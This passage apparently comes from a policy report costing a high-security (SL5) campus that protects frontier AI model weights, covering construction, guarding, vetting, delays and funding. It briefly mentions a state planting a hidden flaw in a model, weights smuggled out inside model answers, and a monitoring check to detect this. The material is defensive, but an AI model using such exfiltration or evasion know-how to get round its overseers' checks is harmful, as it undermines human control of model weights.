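Inspectors from a rival country would also be potential spies, so they might have to work without entering the protected buildings. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this after agreeing in 1987 to ban a class of missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors were stationed at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and their counterparts were stationed at a plant in Utah. They checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Inspectors at the gate of an AI campus could get a good estimate of its computing power by counting the accelerators going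 in and measuring its electricity use. They would learn almost nothing about the model being developed there, and they could not stop someone from carrying its weights out on a pocket-sized drive.

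## Estimating the cost and the delay

Nobody has published a budget for a complete secure AI campus. A planner can make a rough one from the known costs of data centres, classified rooms and nuclear weapons sites, filling the gaps with assumptions. For the illustrative campus, security adds about 8% to 16% to the construction bill, and a year's delay could cost about as much.

### What any large data centre costs

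The research group Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centres. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts their typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. About $30 billion of that buys computing hardware, and the rest pays for buildings, power and cooling equipment, labour and land.

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports other estimates, from $35 billion per gigawatt by the broker Bernstein to $50–60 billion by NVIDIA. Bernstein thinks NVIDIA was probably looking ahead to later, more expensive chips. The manufacturer Foxconn expects a gigawatt of NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

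The illustrative campus's gigawatt includes cooling, so its servers would draw less than that and the bill would be nearer $39 billion. A budget of $44 billion leaves some room for rising prices, though perhaps not enough. *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026) describes a data centre campus for Oracle in Michigan whose price rose from $7 billion to $16 billion by the time the developer secured financing. That $9 billion increase is more than security would add to the illustrative campus's construction cost.

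Epoch AI also estimates what a gigawatt costs per year, counting electricity, maintenance, taxes and a return for investors. The total is about $8.5 billion if the hardware lasts as long as companies usually assume, $13 billion if it lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

### What security adds

Large SCIFs cost about $500 a square foot to build, and small or complex ones often cost more than $1,000, according to Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026). Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000 and predicts that an update to ICD 705 will require more shielding. These prices come mostly from offices, so they are a weak guide to the cost of a data hall that must also remove a gigawatt of heat.

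The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), which expired in 2014, estimated the cost of a SCIF as a multiple of the cost of an ordinary office. For a large, shielded building in the United States facing a high threat, construction added 1.4 times the ordinary cost, and security during construction, including the team that watched the builders, added another 1.3 times. This security therefore made up nearly half of the extra cost, and it is tempting to cut because it isn't visible in the finished building.

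The nuclear weapons complex is the best comparison for guarding costs. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives a security budget of $1.245 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, including $666 million for guards and $235 million for physical security systems. The budget covers eight main sites and about 60,000 staff. Los Alamos received $156 million of this, according to the department's *FY 2027 Laboratory Tables*, and Livermore received $101 million, according to the department's *LLNL FY 2027 Laboratory Tables* (2026). A campus with 1,500 staff and no plutonium might spend less, but it would still have to staff every gate day and night.

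The table leaves out the $44 billion that any data centre of this size would cost. The floor areas, the price of shielded racks, and the percentages for cooling and outside computers are assumptions, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two.

| Security cost | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Secure offices | 300,000 square feet at $500–1,000 | $0.15–0.3 billion |
| Data halls built as Red Zones | 2 million square feet at the same price | $1–2 billion |
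| Shielded racks | 6,900 racks at $50,000–200,000 extra each | $0.35–1.4 billion |
| Separate power and cooling for each Red Zone | 5–10% of the $14 billion non-computing cost | $0.7–1.4 billion |
| Duplicate computers outside the closed network | 1–3% of $44 billion | $0.4–1.3 billion |
| Spare accelerators | 25,000 at $30,000 | $0.75 billion |
| **Total to build** | | **$3.4–7.2 billion** |
| Guards, sensors and site security | Livermore and Los Alamos budgets | $0.1–0.16 billion a year |
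| Network security | The same laboratories' IT and cybersecurity budgets | $0.04–0.08 billion a year |
| Vetting | A full investigation of all staff every year | $0.01 billion a year |
| Destroying failed accelerators | 25,000 a year at $30,000 | $0.75 billion a year |
| **Total to run** | | **$0.9–1.0 billion a year** |

The duplicate computers would screen incoming files in the staging area and give staff ordinary email and web access.

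Destroying failed accelerators is the largest running cost. If engineers could remove and shred only the parts that store data, and the manufacturer accepted the rest under warranty, the yearly total would fall to between $150 million and $250 million. An owner could negotiate this before ordering the chips.

Vetting is cheap by comparison. The main US clearance agency, DCSA (2025), charges other agencies $5,890 for its most thorough standard investigation and $83.40 a year for each person under continuous vetting. A private company can't simply buy these services, and its own checks might cost more. Waiting for results also costs money. Jones's *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs* counts the time a position earns nothing as part of the cost of a hire. If 36 recruits were waiting at any given time, and each cost the campus $500,000 a year in pay or lost work, the delay would cost $18 million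 a year, about twice as much as the investigations.

Secure construction projects can also overrun badly. In 2018 the Energy Department expected its new uranium plant at Y-12 to cost $6.5 billion and open by the end of 2025. The current figures in its budget request are $10.35 billion and January 2032. The department blames contractors, supply chains, labour shortages and its own optimistic planning. Nuclear safety rules make such a plant harder to build than a data centre, but if the campus's security work went over budget by the same 59%, it would cost between $5.4 billion and $11.4 billion.

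### What a month of delay costs

Suppose the accelerators are installed but the campus can't open because a Red Zone has failed inspection. If $30 billion of hardware loses its value evenly over five years, each idle month wastes $500 million. The figure rises to about $750 million if we include the other $14 billion and use Epoch AI's rates, which cover both wear and a return for investors.

A delay before the chips arrive ties up less money, but it still postpones income. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre. They used mainly public data and trust the model's trends more than any single figure. In the United States, a three-month delay reduces the data centre's value by $178 million and a one-year delay by $543 million. Doubling the price of electricity would reduce it by less than the one-year delay.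 The illustrative campus is ten times larger, so its losses would be about $1.8 billion for three months and $5.4 billion for a year.

Government accreditation of a SCIF usually takes 6 to 18 months after construction, according to Plante Moran. Leaving all the hardware idle for that time would cost between $3 billion and $13.5 billion. The owner should therefore have each hall inspected before filling it, with a few racks running so that inspectors can measure stray signals. Opening the halls one at a time would also let the owner use the first hall while builders finished the last.

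### When slower research costs more than the walls

Security also costs money after the campus opens, because researchers get less done. Suppose the computers cost $8.5 billion a year and the researchers about $0.5 billion. If security slows research by 10%, the owner pays $9 billion a year for $8.1 billion worth of work, and loses $4.5 billion over five years.

At that rate, a slowdown of about 8% would cost as much over five years as the lower construction estimate of $3.4 billion, and a slowdown of 16% would cost as much as the higher estimate. The phone ban alone could take up about 4% of researchers' working time. The loss of output might be smaller than that, because computers can keep running while a researcher is at the phone room, but it could be larger if hundreds of accelerators sit idle until someone approves a program.

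The calculation values research at its cost. A developer that expects its next model to earn far more than that would lose more from the same slowdown, and should be willing to spend heavily on faster reviews. Ten extra code reviewers at $500,000 a year each would cost $5 million, while a 1% speedup across the whole campus would be worth $90 million.

### What has to start years ahead

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a US data centre takes about 24 months from approval to running chips. xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, but Berg and Ho (2025) note in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get* that 16 months would usually be very impressive for a similar project. They also cite earlier research finding that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken around five years.

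The first draft of the SL5 standard covers only measures that a developer must plan years in advance. Buildings are the clearest example, because adding shielding to a finished hall would mean emptying it, rerouting its pipes and cables, and leaving its accelerators idle. Idling the whole campus would cost $500 million or more a month. Security features in the chips also take years to develop. The developer needs a screening team and a group of experienced custodians before it can admit hundreds of researchers at once.

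Other measures can wait, as long as the building has room for them. The owner can buy encryption devices and data diodes during construction, and install the slow outgoing cable shortly before opening. Rules on phones, signed code and two-person approval can start on a chosen date, although staff should practise them first. Guards are needed from the first day of construction, because they have to watch the builders.

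### Whether it would be ready in time

Thiergart and colleagues' timetable has SL5 available by 2028 or 2029 and switched on within six months of a decision. A company following it would build the walls and buy the right chips early, run the site under ordinary rules, and impose the full restrictions only when its models became valuable enough. It would pay for construction at the start but delay the slowdown in research until the restrictions took effect.

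Six months is little time for the company to cut its outside connections, finish vetting its researchers, move its code and data through screening, and retrain everyone. Government vetting decisions take about five months, so the company would have to submit nearly all the applications in the first few weeks. It would also have to check that nobody had planted a device or copied the weights while the site ran under looser rules, because closing the network later would not bring back a stolen copy.

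OpenAI has said it expects automated researchers by 2028. The draft, dated March 2026, also quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. A campus approved in December 2026 would have running chips around December 2028 and, if it needed government accreditation, might not be fully approved until mid-2029 or mid-2030. If either forecast is right, the models that most need a secure campus will exist before it opens. The group behind the draft thinks that, on its current course, the industry will probably not reach SL5 before AI automates AI research, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

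A campus that opens late could still protect later models. Until it opens, the developer could move its most valuable model to a smaller secure site, delay training it, or accept a higher risk of theft.

### Who should pay

The financial case for a company to build the campus alone is weak. Leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a company still has its copy after a theft. Spending at least $3.4 billion to protect a model makes sense only if the company counts the loss of its lead over rivals, or the harm a thief could do to other people. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden flaw in a model for use in a war. The flaw would not affect the company's profits in peacetime.

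Isolation could also reduce a company's lead over its rivals. If research slows by 10% for two years at one company but not at its rivals, that company loses 2.4 months relative to them. Suppose it has a six-month lead that a theft would wipe out. Isolation then improves the company's own position if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points. If all the leading companies accepted the same slowdown, none would lose ground to the others, but they could still lose ground to foreign developers outside the agreement.

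Google DeepMind's safety framework reflects this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version that recommends level 4 security for models that can automate AI research, but adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Google DeepMind (2025) describes its recommended levels as the minimum for the field. Nevo criticised the company for planning only level 2 for some models that could help cause mass casualties. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the company raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+" in April 2026. The new standard adds protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups, but is still well short of SL5.

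Nevo wants the US government to pay for much of the work, which would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them. In an emergency, these sites could also hold models that turn out to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale sites would follow, which the government would own and operate with companies, much like the national laboratories. Nevo puts their cost at tens of billions of dollars, which is consistent with a budget spent mostly on ordinary computers. If the government paid only for the security, its share of construction would be $3.4–7.2 billion for a campus of this size.

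Governments have paid for larger projects. At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American economic output, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, according to Berg and Ho. Private money is also plentiful. The biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who argue that governments should offer such a profitable industry faster approvals rather than subsidies. They do not propose security as a condition for faster approval, but a government could add it, as the plan for special compute zones would. Opening a year sooner would be worth about $5.4 billion to the illustrative campus, enough to pay for most or all of its secure construction.

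Money and shared rules may not be enough. One security practitioner says that companies asked to isolate a network completely usually refuse, install something much weaker and call it equivalent. A government could make this harder by tying payments to test results instead of plans. It could, for example, withhold the last 20% of a grant until an outside team had tried for a month to get a dummy weight file out of the enclave and failed. The practitioner also doubts that even the full set of measures could protect a file in daily use for two years against a state's most determined spies, and would rather prepare for the harm after a theft.

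### Cheaper partial measures

A developer that can't afford a full campus, or can't wait for one, could start with smaller steps. The costs below are rough estimates based on the same prices and assumptions.

| Measure | Cost | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a model's answers for hidden data | About 1% of the computing used for answers, if the developer rechecks one in a hundred | Weights leaving a little at a time inside ordinary output | Drives, other cables and staff |
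| Secure rooms for 50 key researchers | $10 million | Conversations about the most valuable insights | Weights, and what researchers say elsewhere |
| A 10-megawatt isolated site for finished models | About $0.5 billion, including computers | One copy of the weights | The copy at the training site |
| A 100-megawatt secure hall on an ordinary site | $0.3–0.7 billion on top of the computers, plus guards | Weights and training, up to the size of the hall | Larger training runs, and work in other buildings |
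| The full campus | $3.4–7.2 billion on top of the computers, plus up to $1 billion a year | Weights, training and much of the research | Recruited staff, altered chips and what people remember |

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes the first of these as a step from SL3 to SL4. The aim is to make a thief need days or years, rather than minutes or hours, to smuggle out the weights unnoticed. Such a check needs no new building, so a developer could use it in a rented data centre. It would work best alongside a limit on outgoing traffic, because a thief who finds an unwatched cable doesn't need to hide the weights in the model's answers.

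For a developer with about a billion dollars to spend on security, the 100-megawatt hall is probably the best value. It would hold 50,000 accelerators, enough to train and study a valuable model, though not the largest the company could build. Two years of guarding at Livermore's rate would add about $200 million. Managers could also compare the output of teams inside the hall with that of similar teams outside, a measurement missing from every budget for a larger campus, before deciding whether to build the rest.
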